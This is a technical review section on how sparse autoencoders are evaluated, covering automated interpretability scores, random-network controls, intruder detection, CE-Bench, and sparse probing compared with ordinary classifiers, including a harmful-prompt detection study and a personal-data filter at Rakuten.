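Researchers use language models to interpret latents because nobody can go through 65,000 of them by hand. Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a language model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then gave an explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and it wrote a short description. Finally, a language model acting as a judge used the description to predict the latent's behaviour on other passages.

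The main scores differ in what the judge has to predict. Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for a Llama 70B judge and 100 passages per latent.

| Score | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage | $588 | 0.59 |
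| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires | $676 | 0.69 |

Simulation is the original method, and its score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Detection and fuzzing need only yes-or-no answers. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page describes a version of fuzzing that marks random tokens in passages that don't activate the latent, at the same rate as tokens are marked in passages that do.

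The same description can score poorly on detection and well on fuzzing. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in legal texts, and the explainer describes it as "the word 'the'". In a detection test, the judge will answer "yes" to nearly every passage, because nearly every passage contains the word. If half the passages activate the latent, the judge will be right about half the time. In a fuzzing test, the marks fall on "the" in the legal passages and mostly on other words elsewhere, so the judge will do well without knowing that the latent fires only in legal texts. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests.

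The human ratings in the table cover 81 descriptions and 700 passages. People rated on a four-point scale how well each description fitted a passage. The correlations show that the scores roughly follow these ratings, but not that people could use the descriptions for anything.

The descriptions also depend on which passages the explainer is given. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the passages where the latent fired most strongly, the descriptions were concise and specific but often failed to predict weaker firing. Passages from the whole range of strengths gave better coverage, though some descriptions became too broad to be informative. A test that uses only the strongest examples would not reveal this difference and would favour descriptions that fit only a small part of what the latent does.

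### Why vague descriptions can score well

Any single latent is inactive on almost all text. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, warns in a blog post that random counterexamples are therefore "a weak signal for precision", meaning they rarely reveal that a description is too broad.

Suppose a latent fires only on passages about terriers, which are 1 in 10,000 passages in the corpus, and the explainer describes it as "dog breeds", which fits 1 in 1,000. A test uses 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 random ones that do not. The judge will recognize all the terrier passages, and there is only about a 9 percent chance that any of the random passages mentions another breed, so the description will usually get a perfect score. But in the whole corpus, nine out of ten passages that fit the description do not activate the latent.

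The same weakness can hide feature absorption, because random passages seldom include the specific cases that a general latent misses.

Harder counterexamples would help, and a language model can write them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing descriptions and tests them with prompts written for the purpose. On Gemma 2 models, its descriptions were better than those from a single attempt. A better explainer helps anyone reading latents, but it complicates comparisons between SAEs because it can raise the score of the same SAE.

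### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection. For each SAE, they sample 1,000 latents that are not permanently inactive. GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent from passages that activate it, then uses the description to judge which of 14 test passages also activate it. Ten of these passages are random, two are the latent's strongest examples, and two come from a sample that favours strong activations.

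The score is the accuracy of the judge's predictions. If accuracy is the share of correct answers, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71, provided that the latent does not activate on any of the ten random passages. A judge that answers "yes" only to two of the four activating passages gets 12 out of 14, or 0.86. The useful range is therefore 0.71 to 1, less than a third of the full scale, and a gap of 0.03 between two SAEs is about a tenth of that range.

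The score a judge gets by always answering "no" also varies between latents. If a latent fires often enough to be active on two of the random passages, that judge gets only 8 out of 14, or 0.57. How often latents fire depends on width and L0, so SAEs that differ in either may have different baselines. Balanced accuracy would fix this by averaging the judge's accuracy on activating passages with its accuracy on silent ones, so that always answering "no" would score 0.5 for any latent.

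SAEs do well on this test compared with other ways of dividing up an activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs scored significantly higher than neurons, PCA components and individual residual stream dimensions. Paulo and colleagues also found SAE latents easier to describe than neurons. When they counted only the most active neurons on each token, the neurons' scores rose but stayed well below the SAEs' scores. Part of the SAEs' advantage may therefore come from their latents firing rarely.

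The score is much less useful for choosing between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues note that the team that introduced Gated SAEs found no statistically significant difference with this kind of evaluation. Researchers at Anthropic compared several designs in 2024 and found that most did about equally well, though all beat the standard ReLU SAE. A test with mostly random counterexamples may be too easy to distinguish between designs whose latents are all fairly specific.

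### SAEs trained on random networks

A language model with random weights has learned nothing from text, so an SAE trained on it should find little worth describing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on several versions:

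- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector

Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and judge 100 latents from each SAE. Their fuzzing score was the chance that the judge would rate a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Randomized versions of smaller models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between randomized and trained versions narrowed as models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much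 text gave similar results for the two models they retested.

The latents suggest an explanation. One latent from an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A random network can support such latents because it still gives each token a consistent input vector, even if that vector is random. The scores collapse in the control, which removes this consistency.

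The mathematics is simple for a single layer that only multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, the output is too:

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

The layer replaces each direction $f_j$ with $W f_j$ but leaves the weights $a_j$ unchanged, so most of them are still zero. An SAE can therefore recover sparse structure that was already in the text. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser. They do not determine which effect matters more in language models.

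To measure how closely latents follow single words, they calculated an entropy for each one. Let $p_t$ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ across its strongest examples:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where one would expect more abstract concepts, but tended to stay low in randomized models. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Entropy showed a difference between trained and randomized models that the average fuzzing score didn't, though it isn't a measure of quality by itself, since latents from the meaningless control also had high entropy.

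The high scores for random networks are accurate in a narrow sense, since a description such as "the word 'trainers'" does predict when that latent fires. But a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found concepts the language model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. Their paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title attributes the problem more clearly to the metrics.

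Heap and colleagues also trained badly undersized SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions and only four latents active on each token. These SAEs were clearly worse than normal ones on explained variance and loss recovered, but their interpretability scores were close to those of normal SAEs. SAEs trained on just a million tokens did get much lower interpretability scores in later layers, so the test can detect some serious failures.

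Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on the trained model and on its untrained version, using 100 million tokens for each. The SAEs on the trained model did significantly better on most of the SAEBench metrics compared, especially sparse probing and SCR. The SAEs on the untrained model scored higher on TPP, but the researchers warn that TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and probes on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy.

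However, the trained model had only a slight advantage on automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the earlier ones partly because they used detection instead of fuzzing. But Heap and colleagues also ran detection tests and again found similar scores for trained and randomized models. The reply therefore defends SAEBench as a whole better than it defends the interpretability score. It also covers only one layer of one small model. Korznikov and colleagues ran a different check, randomizing parts of the SAE instead of the language model. A later section covers their experiments and the noise in repeated runs.

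### Scoring latents without descriptions

A low score from automated interpretation can mean that the latent is incoherent or that the explainer wrote a bad description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which passages activate it, even if its meaning is hard to put into words.

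Their main test is intruder detection. A person or language model sees five passages, four of which activate the latent at a similar strength, and picks the odd one out. The active tokens are marked in those four, and random tokens are marked in the intruder so that it does not stand out. Guessing gives 20 percent accuracy.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time on passages with the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

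Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. This is higher than the 0.69 for fuzzing, but here the people and the model did the same task, whereas the people in the earlier study rated descriptions. Claude usually found latents less interpretable than the people did, so it probably wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for humans to see. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. All these results come from a few researchers judging SAEs for one small model.

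In a variation on the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, a model could only guess which passage was the intruder, and would be right about 20 percent of the time. When the intruder was a weak example among four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 percent of the time. Many latents therefore respond to somewhat different things when they fire weakly, and a label based on their strongest examples will not cover these cases.

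Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute, which uses a small text-embedding model to check whether activating passages are similar. Its scores were mostly near chance and had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy. The embedding model was probably not sensitive enough to which tokens were marked.

Intruder detection doesn't need an explainer, but latents from random networks would probably still score well on it. If four passages have "trainers" marked and a fifth has some other word marked, the intruder is easy to spot whether or not the language model has learned anything.

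Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, remove the judge as well. They used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair share a subject but contrast in perspective or context. For each pair, they average the latents' values over each story to get the vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$ and then calculate two more vectors:

$$C = |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad D = |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$$

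Here $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all the pairs. A large entry in $C$ belongs to a latent that distinguishes the two stories, and a large entry in $D$ to a latent that responds unusually to their subject. The final score is the largest rescaled entry in $C$ plus the largest rescaled entry in $D$, minus 0.25 times the SAE's sparsity value. The rescaling has to compare values across stories or SAEs, because rescaling a single vector to run from 0 to 1 would always make its largest entry 1.

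On 48 SAEs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability score, and the two scores agreed on which SAE was better in 77 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the sparsity term, the figures were 0.55 and 70 percent. But Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench, so the higher figures partly reflect tuning. SAEBench's score also tends to vary with L0, so a sparsity term could improve agreement without containing any information about what the latents mean. Gulko and colleagues excluded Matryoshka SAEs, the designs on which the SAEBench scores diverge most.

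CE-Bench takes little compute and is repeatable, so it is convenient for quick checks during development. But its agreement with SAEBench is weak evidence of interpretability, because SAEBench's own score does not separate designs well. CE-Bench also takes only the largest entry, so the score for a story pair depends on one or two latents out of thousands.

### Testing a latent's role in the model

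All the scores so far depend on when a latent fires. Paulo and colleagues also tested how latents affect the model's output by changing the latents' values while the model generated text. An explainer described the effect, and a judge assigned this description a log-probability, once after reading the altered text and once after reading ordinary text. The intervention score is the first log-probability minus the second. If the judge assigned −17 with the altered text and −20 with the ordinary text, the score would be 3.

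Intervening strongly enough on a latent makes a model repeat a few words, which is easy to describe but reveals little about the latent's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared interventions that changed the model's next-token probabilities by equal amounts. In this comparison, latents from a trained SAE scored higher than latents from a random SAE.

Activating one latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but there was no simple explanation of when the latent fired, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across the latents tested, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so someone who discards latents with low fuzzing scores may lose some whose effects are clear. The correlation doesn't mean that an accurate account of when a latent fires makes its effects harder to predict, because the two scores used different descriptions,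 one of the effects and one of the firing.

An even stricter test would have a language model predict the latents' values from their descriptions, substitute those predictions for the real values, and then run the rest of the original model. If the descriptions captured the information the original model needs, it would still predict text well. Paulo and Belrose report mostly negative results from their earlier attempt at this. Descriptions that do well in detection tests can evidently leave out much of that information.

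### What scores mean for human analysts

An analyst might use latent descriptions to predict how a model will behave or to find the cause of an error. A score would be a good guide for this work if SAEs with higher scores led to better predictions or quicker diagnoses. The human studies behind the scores above only measured whether people and language models agree about descriptions or odd passages.

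*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) comes closer to testing practical understanding. It replaces free-form descriptions of latents with a structured language, and reports from user studies that these descriptions help people build accurate mental models of latents. On automated benchmarks, the structured descriptions were about as accurate as free-form ones, but more concise and consistent. If concision and consistency make latents easier to understand, accuracy scores don't measure something that matters to analysts.

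However, their study concerns how to describe a latent, not how to choose an SAE. A direct test would give analysts the same task using SAEs with different scores and compare the analysts' results. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that SAEBench's score may not reflect the insights researchers gain by examining latents themselves.

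## Detecting a concept with sparse probes and with ordinary classifiers

In sparse probing, researchers start with a concept that people have already labelled, such as French text, and look for latents that detect it. Automated interpretation works in the opposite direction, from a latent to a description in words. Because the labels supply the right answers, sparse probing doesn't need a language model as a judge. Researchers can also use the labels to compare an SAE with ordinary classifiers on the same texts.

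### How k-sparse probing works

Karvonen and colleagues adapted k-sparse probing, which limits a probe to k latents, from earlier work on neurons. For each concept, they take four steps:

1. They run 4,000 labelled texts, each cut to 128 tokens, through the language model and the SAE.
2. They average each latent's value over the tokens of a text, so that every text becomes one vector with an entry for each latent.
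3. They compare each latent's mean value on texts with the concept and on texts without it, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
4. They train a logistic regression on those k values and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

Let $T_1$ be the training texts with the concept, $T_0$ the texts without it, and $z_i(t)$ the value of latent $i$ on text $t$. The difference that decides the selection is:

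$$\Delta_i = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{t \in T_1} z_i(t) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{t \in T_0} z_i(t) \right|$$

This rule is quick but crude. Suppose one latent has the value 2 on every French text and 0 on every other text. Another averages 9 on French texts and 6 on the rest, with a lot of overlap. The differences in means are 2 and 3, so a one-latent probe would use the second latent, even though the first separates French texts from the rest perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues chose the rule because it had done about as well as more complex rules in the earlier work on neurons.

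Their 35 tasks include recognizing the language of a parliamentary speech and the topic of a news article. For the tasks on programming languages, they skip the first 150 characters of each file, because a licence notice there could reveal the answer. They compute scores for k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1.

The same probe can be used to diagnose an SAE or to detect a concept in practice. In diagnosis, if the SAE has a latent for French, a probe on that latent alone should be accurate. In practical detection, someone wants to flag French texts and doesn't care how many latents or raw activations the classifier uses. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing as diagnostic. An SAE could pass the diagnostic test and still be a worse detector than a classifier trained on the full activation.

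### Whether one latent matches a concept

The one-latent score is a weak way to choose between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report that scores fall within a narrow range across designs, widths and levels of L0. Gao and colleagues had already called their own probing score noisy, even though it covered 61 datasets. The best one-latent scores came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, although the ReLU design reconstructs worst.

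In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAE designs on a larger set of tasks, drawn from 113 datasets, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The score does distinguish SAEs from raw activations. When Karvonen and colleagues used the same method to select single numbers from the residual stream instead of latents, accuracy at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was only 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. This baseline is easy to beat, because no single number should match a concept if the model represents concepts as directions spread over many numbers. Some of the SAEs' advantage may also come from having many more latents to choose from than the residual stream has numbers.

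A high one-latent score can also be misleading about what the latent represents. Kantamneni and colleagues found the best single latent for each of their datasets and had GPT-4o describe it. They scored probes by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

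| Task | AUC of the best latent | Automated description of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlours |
| Places in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Male historical figures | 0.892 | References to female individuals |
| Headlines from the Obama years | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation |
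| Three different news topics | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

A probe can use the latent for male figures in reverse, treating its inactivity as a sign that the person is male. For Italy, Kantamneni and colleagues blame the latent's description rather than the latent. The news result is more worrying. One latent did almost perfectly on three topics. It could not have done so by representing all three, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. The news tasks came from SAEBench, but Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token of each text, so the same shortcut may not work when SAEBench averages over 128 tokens. But the 113 datasets are also the basis of sae-probes, and anyone who uses it for diagnosis should check which latents produced the high scores.

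### A comparison on 113 datasets

Practical detection is a harder test for an SAE because its probes must outperform a classifier that uses the whole activation. The encoder formula suggests why this is difficult. When a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on an activation $x$, its value is $w \cdot x + b$, so a probe on that latent ranks the texts on which it fires exactly as a linear probe with the weights $w$ would. Logistic regression on the raw activation can learn those weights or better ones. A probe on several latents is somewhat more flexible because of the thresholds, but it loses whatever the SAE failed to encode.

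An ordinary probe should therefore do better when accurate labels are plentiful. An SAE might help when labels are few, wrong or unrepresentative, because it limits the probe to directions already learned from a large amount of text. The probe then has fewer ways to fit quirks of the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study to look for this advantage.

They deliberately included hard tasks. One is to predict whether a headline appeared on the front page, and another is to predict whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Others concern grammar, emotions in tweets, New York boroughs and types of cancer. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. For each text, they took the activation at the last token from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where ordinary probes did best. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

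For the SAE probes, they used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, always with the highest L0 available, and probes with k = 16 or k = 128. They settled on these after a trial run in which a higher L0 and a larger k gave better probes and width hardly mattered. That trial used the test data, which gives the SAEs a slight advantage. The ordinary methods were:

- logistic regression on the activation
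- logistic regression on its main PCA components
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

To measure what SAEs add to the ordinary methods, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the quiver of arrows. They picked the method with the best AUC on validation data held out from training, then recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods, each of which had ten settings to choose from, and once with the SAE probes added.

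Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner with both methods would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC, so adding it to the toolkit would lower the test AUC from 0.90 to 0.88. The procedure thus counts the harm from methods that do well only on the validation data, as well as the benefit from methods that also improve the test results.

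| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | SAE probe chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent of examples have the concept | Toolkit with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
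| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues could not use them to choose a method. Instead, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

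The procedure did choose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in the difficult conditions, and it broke ties in their favour when data were scarce. Adding six SAE probes may create more chances to pick one that only looks good, but the SAE probes also lost when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best of them directly with the baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE probes won clearly on a few datasets but again gave no average advantage.

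The shifted data show one way latents fail. For three of the eight tasks, the researchers translated the test texts from English into other languages. The "living room" latent's AUC fell from 0.99 on English texts to 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers tried the phrase in English and 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. It detected the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, which was not apparent from its English AUC or its description.

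They also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in AUC on shifted data. For three of the tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight latents in a probe by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data for two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. Those gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so most of the drop came from the relevant latents.

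### How stronger baselines removed the gains

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the study's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, say their results became "substantially more negative" after an earlier post. They had hoped SAEs would outperform the baselines. Several times they found an apparent advantage, but it shrank or disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

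One such advantage appeared on very noisy datasets because the researchers chose the best method by its test score. Suppose two probes both have a true AUC of 0.80, and each measured score is equally likely to be 0.78 or 0.82. The higher score will be 0.82 three times out of four, so it averages 0.81. Adding a second probe then seems to gain 0.01, though both probes are equally good. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell which method would do better.

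SAE probes also gained an advantage from using more than the last token. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a dataset about biological weapons. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets, compared with 2.2 percent for SAE probes that used only the last token.

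The baseline at Anthropic had also used highest values, but of the individual numbers in the residual stream. That treatment suits latents and damages raw activations. If two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), taking the highest value of each number gives (3, 3), which points in a direction that neither token had. Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline, an attention probe, which learns two vectors. For a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its score is:

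$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot x_r}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe extracts from it. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines included this probe and both sides could use one token or many. In recognizing happy tweets, for example, the best SAE probe scored 0.853, compared with 0.787 for logistic regression on the last token and 0.851 for the attention probe.

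Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related data. They pooled latents over many tokens and set each latent to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the ordinary probes in that comparison saw only one token. In their own tests, the thresholds made SAE probes worse.

The remaining advantage of SAEs was in finding faults in the data. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, the best SAE latent fired mainly on punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They later ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. The SAE led them to the fault first, but the ordinary probe could have done so with less compute.

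A similar case involved CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not. One latent fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. Ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, but here the SAE kept some advantage. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, a classifier using only that latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A classifier with a single latent has little capacity to fit the errors in its training labels. On all sentences together, the two were about equally accurate.

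Subhash and Josh still consider this kind of work the best current case for SAEs, because existing tools such as Neuronpedia made it much easier. They add that someone checking an ordinary probe might miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important, whereas an SAE lists several latents separately. They did not measure how much time an SAE saves.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

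In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a single task with direct practical value in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to recognize prompts that ask a model for help with something harmful. They cared most about prompts unlike the training data, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model past its safety training.

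They expected SAEs to do well here. A probe on the raw activations can pick up any cue that happens to separate the training examples, but they thought a probe on a few latents would have to rely on the main concepts, such as danger or violence, which should carry over to new prompts.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar test set used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar test set 3,850.

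They took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Most probes used the highest value across the prompt, but using only the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Information about the request seems to collect there, which may be why using many tokens helped less than it had in Anthropic's work.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with more latents, about 20 by the team's summary, fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts. But they did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, while the ordinary probe hardly did, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

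The team considered whether they had used the wrong SAEs. Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on conversations written by the chat model, so the team trained new SAEs on such data and also trained existing ones further. Both helped, but closed only about half of the gap. The method of choosing latents made little difference, since picking those with the largest mean difference worked about as well as a penalized regression that selects latents jointly.

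Another experiment, which did not limit the number of latents, compared a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation with one trained on the activation itself. Using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it lowered the score by 0.048 with the Gemma Scope SAE and 0.039 with a retrained one. If these are differences in AUC, the largest drop means that the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered more for unfamiliar prompts than for familiar ones.

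The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE helped expose flaws in the training data and fixing them also helped the ordinary probe. Early on, an SAE latent for question marks separated the two training datasets very well, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental cues before the final test. They suspect they could have found the cues without SAEs, given more time.

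Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs, at least for a while. They based this on their own experiment, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, other teams' failures at removing knowledge and at steering, and known faults such as absorption. They still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### From a lost comparison to a verdict on SAEs

Losing to an ordinary probe does not by itself make an SAE useless. Getting from the one to the other takes four premises:

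1. A good SAE represents a concept such as harmful intent with one or a few latents.
2. A classifier that uses only those latents generalizes better than one that can use the whole activation.
3. The experiments gave SAEs a fair chance.
4. Detecting concepts that people have already labelled is a fair test of what SAEs are for.

Whether a few latents should be enough depends on the concept. Harmful intent may combine many simpler concepts and depend on the values of whoever wrote the labels. Smith and colleagues give this as one possible explanation, and another is that their SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly. A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh argued that even an ideal SAE, with a perfect latent for every feature, might do worse than an ordinary classifier. Gemma-2-9B may have no feature for whether one half of a text follows from the other. An ordinary classifier could still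 do reasonably well by combining many weak clues, but a probe limited to a few latents could not.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on SAEBench, made the sharpest objection to the premise about generalization. He argued that the premise, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, is not really a claim about SAEs. If it is false, sparse probes will do worse than ordinary classifiers however good the SAE is. On this view, the results are evidence against interpretable classification in general, in a setting where Marks saw no strong reason to expect it to help.

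Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that if practical value is to justify SAEs, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the ordinary probe's, but he thought a large gap meant either that the SAE failed to find the right concepts or that harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts. The gap depends on k, however. It was wide with a single latent, but Smith and colleagues describe it as mostly closed with five or more, apart from weaker transfer to unfamiliar prompts.

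Marks is right about the sparse probes, but some of the evidence does not depend on the disputed premise. The probe on the reconstruction could use every direction, just as the ordinary probe could, but it did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE caused that loss. The "living room" latent is also a fault for anyone who wanted one latent for the concept in all languages, though it might be accurate if Gemma represents the English phrase separately.

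Marks thinks a fairer experiment would have a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test on three tasks, using o1 in place of the person, and found small but real gains.

Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, chosen because ordinary probes did best there. The same commenter objected that a concept might have a clean latent at some other layer. Someone in the discussion replied that this could favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made much difference. No experiment in the study settles this. Other choices helped the SAEs, including selecting k and L0 on test data and breaking ties in their favour.

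The last premise is open to the objection that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has labelled. Marks and Nanda agree that generating hypotheses is a promising use, and a later section covers the discovery of unknown concepts. Smith and colleagues reply that if SAEs were a large advance, tasks where they outperform other methods should be easier to find. They cite several failures besides their own, including work at Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. SAEs also lost to other methods on the detection half of AxBench, which the section on steering describes. These failures are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that someone with labelled examples should train an ordinary probe first, but much weaker evidence about uses without labels.

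### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a case where SAE probes did beat other probes. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. It could not train on customers' real data for privacy reasons, so the classifiers had to learn from artificial messages and work on real ones in English and Japanese.

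Goodfire ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the main one and trained probes to detect personal data in messages by classifying each token. The SAE had 32,768 latents, eight for every dimension of the activation. On artificial messages like those in training, the SAE probes beat ordinary probes in Japanese and in mixed Japanese and English, but not in English alone. On real messages, the SAE probes, which Rakuten put into use, found a larger share of the personal data than ordinary probes or attention probes did, and their performance fell less between artificial and real messages.

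Several differences from the earlier studies could explain the result. Goodfire suggests that the shift from artificial to real messages was larger, that its smaller SAE split concepts less, and that classifying tokens differs from classifying whole prompts. Llama 3.1 8B also has no official support for Japanese. Goodfire's use of decision trees on both latents and raw activations may have contributed too, because a tree splits on one input at a time, which suits latents better than individual residual stream values. However, Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier did best for each kind of input, and the attention probes don't have this limitation.

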